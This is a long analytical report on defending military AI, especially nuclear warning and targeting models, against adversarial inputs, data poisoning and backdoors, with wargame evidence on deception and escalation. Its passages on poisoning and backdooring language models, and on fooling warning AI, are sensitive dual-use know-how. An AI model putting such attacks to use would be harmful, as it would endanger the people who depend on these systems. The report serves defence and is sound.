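Many machine-learning defences failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them. The fair test of a defence is whether it would hold against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the model's weights, except the keys. A few defences pass, but only against small changes to an input or a small number of poisoned examples. Protection against larger deceptions has to come from the system around the model, including its sensors, data links, software and staff.

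### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. They look for the weights w that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max error(w, x + δ, y), with no number in δ larger than ε.

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, and ε limits the size of that change, as before. For each batch of images, the training program finds the changes that most increase the error with the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images.

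In the earlier model for finding missile launchers, for example, an attacker could lower the total by 1.0 by slightly changing all 1,000 features. Suppose 100 of the features are strong signs of a launcher and supply 0.5 of the 0.8 margin. Adversarial training would push the weights of the other 900 towards zero. The same attack would then lower the total by only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still detects the launcher. But the 900 weaker features also carried some information, so the model now makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

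*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this cost by comparing 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the figures for the most robust model on each of three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 categories.

| Collection | Largest change, out of 255 brightness levels | Robust model, attacked images | Robust model, ordinary images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
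|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better results may exist now. All three records belong to a method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, which suppresses small variations in a trained model's internal values. In *MeanSparse* (2024), they tested their method against an attack designed to get round it. On a small model, accuracy under attack was still 55.3 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent without the method.

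Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because an altered image can become hard for anyone to recognise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people would label about 90 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. This rough figure comes from a handful of people, who looked only at the images that a robust network had got wrong.

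Adversarial training does not depend on secrecy, but it doesn't stop every attack. On ImageNet, the attacks changed the answer for about 21 per cent of the images that the robust model otherwise got right. If a state could choose among five scenes, each with an independent 21 per cent chance of fooling the model, it would have about a 69 per cent chance (1 − 0.79⁵) of finding at least one that worked. These attacks edit pixels directly, which is much easier than altering a real launcher. But training against one kind of change may not protect against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and reports failures that the usual test had missed.

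### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a better attack will not succeed. A certified defence does, within a stated limit. The best-known one for large image models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. An attacker cannot change that answer with any alteration shorter than

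R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- R is the certified radius. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
- pB is the probability that it gives the second most common answer.
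- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, below which a share p of the values lie.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model classifies 99 per cent of the noisy copies as "launcher" and 1 per cent as "lorry". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because an alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the answers must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for any possible model. In this example, an alteration of length 0.5 could reduce the share of "launcher" answers from 99 per cent to 91 per cent at worst. An alteration would need a length of at least 1.16 to reduce the share to half.

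The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee still holds if an attacker steals the weights or learns σ. The owner must draw fresh noise for every image, because an attacker who could predict the noise might tailor an alteration to those particular copies. The owner also has to estimate pA and pB from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues achieved 49 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues raised these figures to 74, 64 and 29 per cent by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before classification. They tested only 100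 images, so each figure could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points.

They also classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate its guarantee. At a millisecond per copy, that would take ten seconds on one chip, twice the time that the Pentagon's request for space-threat software allows for an alert. An owner could split the work among many chips, or use fewer copies and accept a weaker guarantee.

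### Voting among separately trained models

A similar vote can protect against poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed this procedure:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of, say, 250 parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All 250 models classify a new input, and the system gives the most common answer.

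Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 180 models answer "rocket" and 70 answer "fire". At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from "rocket" to "fire", cutting the 110-vote lead by two, so 55 poisoned examples would tie the vote at 125 each. The system withstands 55 poisoned examples if ties go to "rocket", and 54 if they go to "fire". Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different parts, so the system is certain to withstand only about 27 altered examples.

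An attacker who knows the formula can choose which parts the poisoned examples go into, but each example still changes at most one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger works only because of poisoned training data.

Each model learns from only a small fraction of the data, which limits this defence. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added or removed examples. For CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, they could guarantee it against only nine. The guarantee was much stronger when the attacker could change only the labels, because every model could then learn from all the images and only the labels had to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10 this version withstood over 300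 false labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees against false labels, with the data divided into far fewer parts, by analysing the models themselves, though its method applies to very wide networks.

Splitting an archive of 2,000 missile tracks into 250 parts would leave each model with only eight, which is almost certainly too few. If a model needs at least 100 tracks, there can be only 20 parts, and even a unanimous vote withstands no more than ten poisoned tracks. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds that if a model needs n clean examples to learn a task, a set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones, or 20 in this case, whatever the defence. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but if it is right, voting is already close to the best possible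 defence.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the approach to language models. They assume an attacker who knows the model's design, the data and the training settings. They prove that this attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase, because the older guarantee would count even a harmless change of wording as a failure. In one test, they certified an AI agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5 per cent of the training data. In practical tests of backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48 per cent to under 6 per cent.

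Running many language models for every answer is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that they have not solved this. The owner of an intelligence system would also probably build all the models from the same commercial base model, and the vote would not protect against a backdoor already in that base model.

### Where the proofs stop

These proofs cover only very small alterations. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, or ten pixels by 80. Changing each of the about 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture by 4 levels, the limit in the adversarial-training test, gives an alteration of length 6. So does changing every colour value in a patch seven pixels wide by half the scale. Even the smallest useful camouflage is therefore likely to exceed the certified radius.

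A decoy is a different problem because it puts a new object in front of the camera instead of altering a picture of a launcher. If a plywood decoy is good, a smoothed model will classify nearly all the noisy copies of its picture as "launcher" and can certify that result. The certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the picture would not affect the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the launcher is real.

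The poisoning guarantee doesn't cover the false precedent either, for a similar reason. When a rival sends out extra launchers one week in four, a quarter of the weekly records contain the deception. However the records are divided, nearly every part will include some of those weeks, so the models trained separately on each part would learn the same wrong lesson.

### Data links and checked software

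Authenticated data links fully meet Kerckhoffs's requirement. A satellite and a ground station share a secret key. For each message, the satellite uses the key to calculate a tag, a short number that depends on every bit of the message. The ground station repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its tag does not match. With a 128-bit tag, a forger who knows the method but not the key has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing the tag on each try. If someone steals the key, the owner can change it. Each message also contains a running count, so the ground station can reject replays of old recordings, like those Stuxnet used at the Iranian plant.

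Keys can also separate exercises from real warnings. If NORAD's displays in 1979 had accepted only data tagged with the sensors' keys, they could have rejected the simulated attack, as long as the computer running the simulation did not hold those keys. But tags don't protect against an intruder who controls the satellite's computer before it calculates the tag, or the warning display after the tag has been checked.

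Machine-checked proofs can make it harder to take over those computers. In formal verification, a programmer states exactly what a program must or must not do, writes a mathematical proof that it complies for every permitted input, and has another program check each step. An attacker who reads the code still cannot find an input that breaks the rule, unless the rule is misstated or one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

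Until recently, such proofs took too much labour to be practical for most software. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Some of the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in this work, argues that AI could make proof practical on a large scale, so that owners would no longer depend on fixing each flaw before somebody exploits it. Galois has a commercial interest in this, but the 123 libraries are good evidence that the labour required is falling.

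The owner of a warning system could try to prove that no incoming message can crash the program that reads it, or that exercise data can never reach the live display. Nobody could prove in this way that a model recognises missile attacks, because nobody can define a missile attack exactly in terms of pixels.

### Two kinds of sensor

The American rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree also works well against an attacker who knows about it. Someone with a complete copy of the software would still have to fake both the infrared signal and the radar track.

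The rule prevents fewer false alarms when the sensors fail for the same reasons. Suppose the satellites and the radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both do so on one day in a million. If one in ten of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radars, both raise a false alarm on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The rule gives less protection against an attacker who wants to hide a real attack, because blocking either signal prevents confirmation. The owner needs a plan for when the radar breaks down or is attacked. If the plan lets the satellites confirm an attack alone, the attacker can disable the radar and then has only the satellites to deceive. If the satellites can't confirm it alone, disabling the radar leaves the attack unconfirmed. One compromise is to let either sensor alert people and require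 both before anyone considers retaliation. But radar confirmation takes time, and missiles from a nearby submarine may leave very little.

### Models that fail together

An owner can also have different teams build several models and investigate whenever the models disagree. Experience with ordinary software suggests that this works less well than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Individual programs rarely failed in a million tests, but several failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance, because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

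Models for nuclear warning or targeting would have other causes of failure in common, even if separate teams built them:

- **Simulations.** If every team uses the same simulator, a wrong assumption about how warheads slow down affects every model.
- **Suppliers.** A backdoor in a commercial base model, or a flaw in a shared software library, can reach all the systems built on it.
- **Reports.** Two language models may read different documents that repeat one agent's story, as happened with Curveball's claims about Iraq.
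- **Physical deception.** A good decoy can fool models that use different sensors, as the buoy with a false broadcast position did.
- **Surprise.** No model has data from a real nuclear attack, so all of them may misjudge one that differs from the simulations.

Using different suppliers and separate simulators would reduce some of these risks, at considerable cost. It would do little against a good decoy or a kind of attack nobody had imagined.

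### Human review and the Minab school strike

Governments rely heavily on people to catch a model's mistakes. An American strike in Iran showed that several human reviews can miss the same error, even when no enemy interferes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

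The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers later looked at the building several times using seven-year-old images, but did not update the database.

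Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The people interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Semafor also reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

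Six months later, reports about the Pentagon's own investigation did mention AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American media reports, says investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven targeting software to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

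The earlier and later accounts are compatible. People failed to update the database, and some of them assumed that the software would catch such failures. There is no good public evidence that AI misread an image of the school. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November 2026, four months after The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported the delay, so how much each cause contributed remains uncertain.

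Repeated review helps only if the reviewers have different information. If three reviewers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of spotting an error, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If the evidence of the error is missing from the file they all use, they miss it every time. An adversary who could keep one old record in a database, or remove one correction, could therefore get a mistake past any number of careful reviewers.

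Reviewers also need time. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If a proper check of each target took half an hour, 21 people would have to work around the clock to check them all in a day. Reviewers might have only minutes to check a nuclear warning.

An attacker can study human judgement too. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real American attack to involve many more. That was good reasoning about a malfunction, but someone faking an attack could learn of such an expectation and show more missiles. Petrov also noted that ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and a forger would find it much harder to fake that confirmation as well. Human review is most useful when the reviewer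 can check evidence that was not in the model's data, such as a new photograph or a raw radar feed.

Even then, people may not use the opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop held that year, where participants discussed research showing that people sometimes follow a machine's directions despite obvious reasons not to. Participants also worried that officers would lose skills they no longer practised, and panic if the AI failed.

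### Testing with full access

The most direct way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle is to give a friendly team everything a thief might get and have them attack the system. Such testing is known as red-teaming. The team needs the weights, the code, a description of every defence and time to design attacks for that particular system. If they have less than a thief would, the system may pass only because the testers lacked information.

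A good test result has limited meaning even when the testers have full access to the system. If 300 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure does not apply to attacks the testers did not think of. Full access also creates more copies of the system and more people who know its weaknesses, so the testers need the same vetting as its operators. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recommends expanding the American vetting programme for nuclear personnel as AI enters command systems.

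*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, contains the most specific public proposals for testing AI in NC3. It recommends simulating the full range of known attacks, including poisoning and prompt injection, and observing how the software and its operators behave. It also recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Under the proposals, the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal.

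The 2026 report adds tests for false alarms and for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. It also warns against assuming that general methods for testing AI will be good enough for nuclear systems. Neither document explicitly says that testers should have the weights. Without that requirement, a system could pass the tests even if its security depends on keeping the weights secret.

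### What American law and policy require

The principle of positive human action in the defence authorisation act for 2025 concerns who carries out a nuclear decision, but it sets no standard for the data or software behind the advice that informs the decision. In February 2025, participants at the Federation's workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for assessing uses of AI in NC3.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on protecting AI from threats including tampering, prompt injection and model extraction, with standards for testing and monitoring. It also requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department, covering data poisoning, insider threats and theft. These provisions apply to military AI in general and leave the details to the Pentagon. They do not require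 a nuclear decision-support system to remain secure after its algorithm is stolen.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the ability to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That may be reasonable for office work, but it leaves little time to attack a model thoroughly, retrain it and test it again. Commercial models could also spread from office work to more sensitive jobs without a deliberate decision. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool approved for support work is used for a riskier nuclear task.

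## How would subversion, or belief in it, change the risk of nuclear war?

A weakness in a rival's AI can make a nuclear-armed state feel safer or tempt it to attack, depending on what the AI does. Geist and Lohn described both effects in 2018. A state whose rival uses AI to track its mobile missile launchers may fear losing them all in a surprise attack. If it believes it can fool that AI, it can rely on its second-strike force again and has less reason to fire early in a crisis or build more missiles. But a state that believes it can fool the AI that warns its rival of an attack may decide that it could strike first and escape retaliation. Either belief can change leaders' decisions even if the deception would fail.

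### Hiding enough missiles to retaliate

A deception can protect a second-strike force without working very well. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and a rival's AI has a 97 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the rival finds all 100 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If camouflage lowers the chance for each launcher to 90 per cent, the rival finds them all about once in 38,000 attempts. Deterrence may not need much more than this near-certainty that at least one launcher will survive. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, who thought that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

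In practice the chances are not independent, so a state would be wise to use several kinds of camouflage in case its rival learns to see through one. The rival must also doubt its own tracking. If only the hiding state knows that the camouflage works, the rival may still attack because it believes it can destroy every launcher. The hiding state can create doubt without revealing much, for example by announcing that it has hundreds of decoys without saying which vehicles they are.

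Fear that its mobile missiles could be tracked may already have influenced Russia's nuclear forces. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia once expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It then seems to have changed its mind because of American threats to the mobile missiles, and it developed Sarmat, a new large missile for silos. An enemy knows where the silos are, so Russia might have to launch these missiles while enemy warheads were still on their way, which would leave little time to check an alarm. Better ways of hiding mobile missiles could ease the pressure to launch early, but perhaps only until a rival retrained its AI to find them. A state that learned during a crisis that a rival had done this might suddenly fear for missiles it had thought safe.

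### Could an attacker rely on fooling the warning system?

A successful first strike requires much more than hiding a few launchers. The deception must work on the day of the attack, the rival's officers and other sensors must also miss the attack, the confusion must last until the warheads land, and the warheads must destroy nearly every weapon that could retaliate. If each condition has an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, the plan has a 66 per cent chance of working, which leaves about a one in three chance of nuclear retaliation.

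The last condition is usually much harder to meet than that, because submarines at sea can survive an attack even without warning. Fooling a warning system is therefore most useful against a state that keeps most of its weapons in silos or at air bases and would have to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrived.

The attacker also could not find out before a war how well the deception would work. Engineers could test it on a stolen copy of the model, but the copy might be out of date and would not show how the rival's officers would react. A realistic test would require disguised missile launches. Hundreds would have to succeed before the attacker could be confident of the method, and the rival might notice the first one without revealing it.

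A well-informed leader would therefore have little reason to risk a country's survival on such a deception. The greater danger is a leader who hears only that the method worked every time on the copy. Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest time is just after AI gains a new ability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even if nobody could rely on fooling a warning system, the possibility would affect how far leaders trust it. Suppose that on each day of a crisis:

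- the chance of a real attack, p, is 1 in 10,000;
- the chance that the system detects a real attack, d, is 99 per cent;
- the chance of an accidental false alarm, f, is 1 in 100,000.

Over a million such days, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10 accidental alarms. So 99 out of 109 alarms, or about 91 per cent, would be real.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day, g, that somebody fakes an attack well enough to set off the alarm. This adds 100 false alarms, and only 99 out of 209, or about 47 per cent, are now real. The general formula, which is accurate when attacks and false alarms are rare, is

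chance that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + f + g).

Making the system more reliable would not help much if some alarms were faked. Cutting accidental alarms to a tenth would raise the share of alarms that are real from 91 to 99 per cent without fakes, but only from 47 to 50 per cent with them. In peacetime, when the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 10 million, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real even without fakes, so a false alarm would be much easier to dismiss than in a crisis.

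Trust can fall in this way without anyone faking an attack. If leaders merely believe that g is 1 in 10,000, they will think a genuine alarm has only a 47 per cent chance of being real.

Their next step depends on what they think they would lose by waiting. At 91 per cent, the odds that the attack is real are about 10 to 1, and at 47 per cent they are slightly worse than even. A leader who thinks that launching on a false alarm would be five times as bad as waiting through a real attack would launch in the first case and wait in the second. Waiting prevents a nuclear war if the alarm is false, but if the attack is real, the leader may still be asking for confirmation when the warheads destroy the missiles or the command post. A state with submarines at sea can tolerate that risk better than one whose weapons are all in silos. The second state might launch despite the doubt or, before a crisis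 reaches that point, give local commanders the authority to launch on their own.

If an adversary might be able to suppress alarms, the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. In the example, the chance that an attack is under way on a day without an alarm is about 1 in a million. If the adversary can reduce detection from 99 to 50 per cent, that chance rises to 1 in 20,000. Leaders who suspect this may put their forces on alert even without an alarm.

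*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the places where a state merges data from its sensors are more vulnerable than the sensors. A false reading from one sensor stands out when other kinds of sensor disagree with it, and an attacker would need a separate method to hack each kind. But a small manipulation where the data are merged could make operators distrust everything they see. Schneider thinks this could make accidental nuclear use extremely likely. That seems too strong, since distrust can also make leaders wait. Distrust is most dangerous if it leads them to put weapons on alert or give up central control of them.

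### Why a third party might fake an attack

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, mention the danger that a hostile state or group could hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies, which Cold War strategists called a catalytic war. A third party that fakes an attack risks retaliation only if someone finds out it was responsible.

A much cruder deception has already provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016 a fake news site reported that an Israeli defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the dispute went no further. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

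Hackers can also make an attack look like somebody else's work. Those who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues in their software that pointed to North Korea. Researchers exposed the trick within weeks, but investigators would not have that long during a missile alarm. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Still, few governments would gain from provoking a nuclear war between two other states. Fallout and economic collapse could reach the instigator, and any survivors would have reason to seek revenge. The rivals might also telephone each other before either launched. A third party is more likely to want something short of war, such as a mobilisation or the end of peace talks, and a less convincing fake could be enough to cause that.

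### Why a secret advantage cannot deter

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why a state that found a weakness in its rival's nuclear systems could rarely use it as a threat. A vague threat would sound like a bluff, but one detailed enough to be believable would reveal what the victim needed to fix. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because an enemy who knew about them still had no good defence, whereas hacking depends on secrecy. The Stuxnet worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but Gartzke and Lindsay note that defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

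Keeping a weakness in a rival's AI secret can make war more likely. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points, war would cost each of them 10, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it all. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 points from fighting, so both would do better to accept any split between 40–60 and 60–40. Now suppose one state can secretly exploit a weakness in the other's AI, which raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. It expects 70 points from war and will not settle for less. Its rival, unaware of this, still expects 40. Together they want 110 points, so no split satisfies both. If the first state reveals its advantage, the rival fixes the weakness and each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

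The losses from nuclear war would far exceed 10 points, so a small advantage should not ruin a bargain between nuclear states. The danger arises if one side believes that a secret weakness in the other's deterrent will let it avoid retaliation. It then sees little reason to back down, while the other side keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. Many scholars worry that a victim will discover the hacking and launch its weapons before it loses the ability to. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a victim who never discovers the hacking, because one who does might compromise instead of launching.

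Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme described in documents that reached an East German intelligence officer. The details remain sketchy, but the programme included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to give false orders in computer-simulated voices. They infer that such methods would have made sense only as part of a massive strike, not as a warning, because the enemy would eventually recover and fix the problem.

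A wargame study reported in War on the Rocks, a defence website, found that threats of cyber attack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change course. This partly fits the argument, but the researchers did not think the players doubted the other side's ability to carry out the attack.

An attack on a warning AI would usually have the same drawback, because demonstrating it would prompt the owner to retrain the model or rely more on other sensors. But Gartzke and Lindsay allow that some weaknesses may take too long to fix during a crisis. This may be true of some weaknesses in AI, since retraining often leaves a model open to similar tricks. If so, a state could reveal such a weakness and still threaten to exploit it.

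### A wargame about hacking NC3

Experiments can show how people respond to such an advantage, though only in invented crises. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and seized it. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

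The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first group had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
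|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit used them. Teams that were merely vulnerable tended to be more careful, and many of their players said they doubted their own weapons would work. This is evidence against the common fear that a state will strike first because it thinks somebody has hacked its nuclear systems.

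Having an exploit made players bolder. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 intended to hack its NC3, and 19 of those would also have attacked by other means, such as air strikes. Over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit put one in their plans anyway. Players tended to overestimate the exploit and play down the vulnerability, although the game described the two in almost the same uncertain terms.

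The finding about nuclear use is based on very few teams. If the groups were roughly equal in size, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent is about three. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no opposing team responded to the players' moves. Most importantly for AI, the exploit blocked launches instead of fooling a warning system. The game is therefore fairly good evidence that people trust a secret advantage too much, but only indirect evidence of how they would act if they could deceive an AI.

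Worryingly, some vulnerable teams also gave lower-level commanders permission to launch or made retaliation automatic, so that the neighbour could not prevent it by hacking the central command. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only attacked its NC3.

### Players who discounted the machine's advice

The wargame gave players no AI adviser. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, describes a tabletop exercise that did. Project participants included senior US officials and AI researchers. Players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they had to decide how to use AI that merged intelligence, supported decisions and helped with targeting, and to deal with attacks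 on the decision-support system.

The players had more confidence in human sources than in the AI. They feared that somebody had poisoned its data, especially when a single system merged all the intelligence, and worried that leaders might misjudge when to trust it. Most had few objections to a tool for reducing casualties, but one for estimating the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it did, but not to act on its advice.

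This seems to conflict with Shanahan's warning that officers will trust machines too much under pressure. The reason may be that the exercise invited players to think about attacks on the AI, while a busy officer using a familiar system might not think of them. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that distrust may fade as people get used to AI. They do not report how many players took part or measure how much the players discounted the AI's advice, so the exercise cannot show whether distrust or excessive trust would prevail in a real crisis.

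### Handing the launch to a machine

Leaders who fear that hackers could block their orders may consider making retaliation automatic, as some teams in the wargame did. Schwartz and Horowitz tested another possible motive, that an automatic threat may be more frightening. They circulated an earlier version of their study in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO fights back with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions, Western intelligence confirms that the threat is in force.

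- **800 members of the British public, 2023.** People who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. The share strongly opposed to fighting back rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The estimated chance of an accidental launch rose by over 13 points.
- **About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024.** With milder wording, the automatic threat was again more believable, but its effect on support for fighting back was not statistically significant.
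- **117 British members of Parliament, 2024.** Support for fighting back was about nine points lower when the threat was automatic. But the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think the automatic system was more likely to cause an accident.

The results give a government some reason to think automation would help it intimidate an opponent, though the evidence is inconsistent. They also come from a survey, so they don't measure what a cabinet would do.

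The scenario did not mention that somebody might deceive the AI. In the alarm example, a system that launched at every alarm would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of launching by mistake from accidents alone, and an 11 in 100,000 chance once fakes were included. A human might pause at an alarm with a 47 per cent chance of being real, but the automatic system would not, so a third party would need to deceive only the machine. Automating retaliation to protect it from hackers could therefore give them a more direct way to start a war.

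### If AI stays away from launch decisions

Many of these risks would stay small if states kept AI well away from launch decisions, and most states probably will. Leaders have generally wanted to keep the power to launch for themselves. The Soviet Union reportedly rejected a fully automatic retaliation system in favour of Perimetr, which left the final decision to people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, although Russia has not. Covert control over a nuclear command system would also be extremely hard to gain, according to Lindsay (2019) in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*.

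Some experimental evidence also suggests that AI may matter less in a crisis than people fear. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023, whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. Changing what players knew about how much AI a rival power used had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games concerned a rival's use of AI in general, and players might respond differently if they learned of a particular weakness they could exploit.

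The case for small effects is strongest for warning systems, where separate sensors and human judgement can limit what a deceived AI does. It is much weaker for AI that tracks missile launchers. Geist and Lohn point out that if an attacker could fire from close enough to hit a launcher within a few minutes, even conventional weapons might destroy it. Leaders would be more willing to use conventional weapons than nuclear ones, so the threat would be more believable. A state that feared such an attack might launch early to avoid losing its missiles, even if its rival had promised never to involve AI in a nuclear launch.

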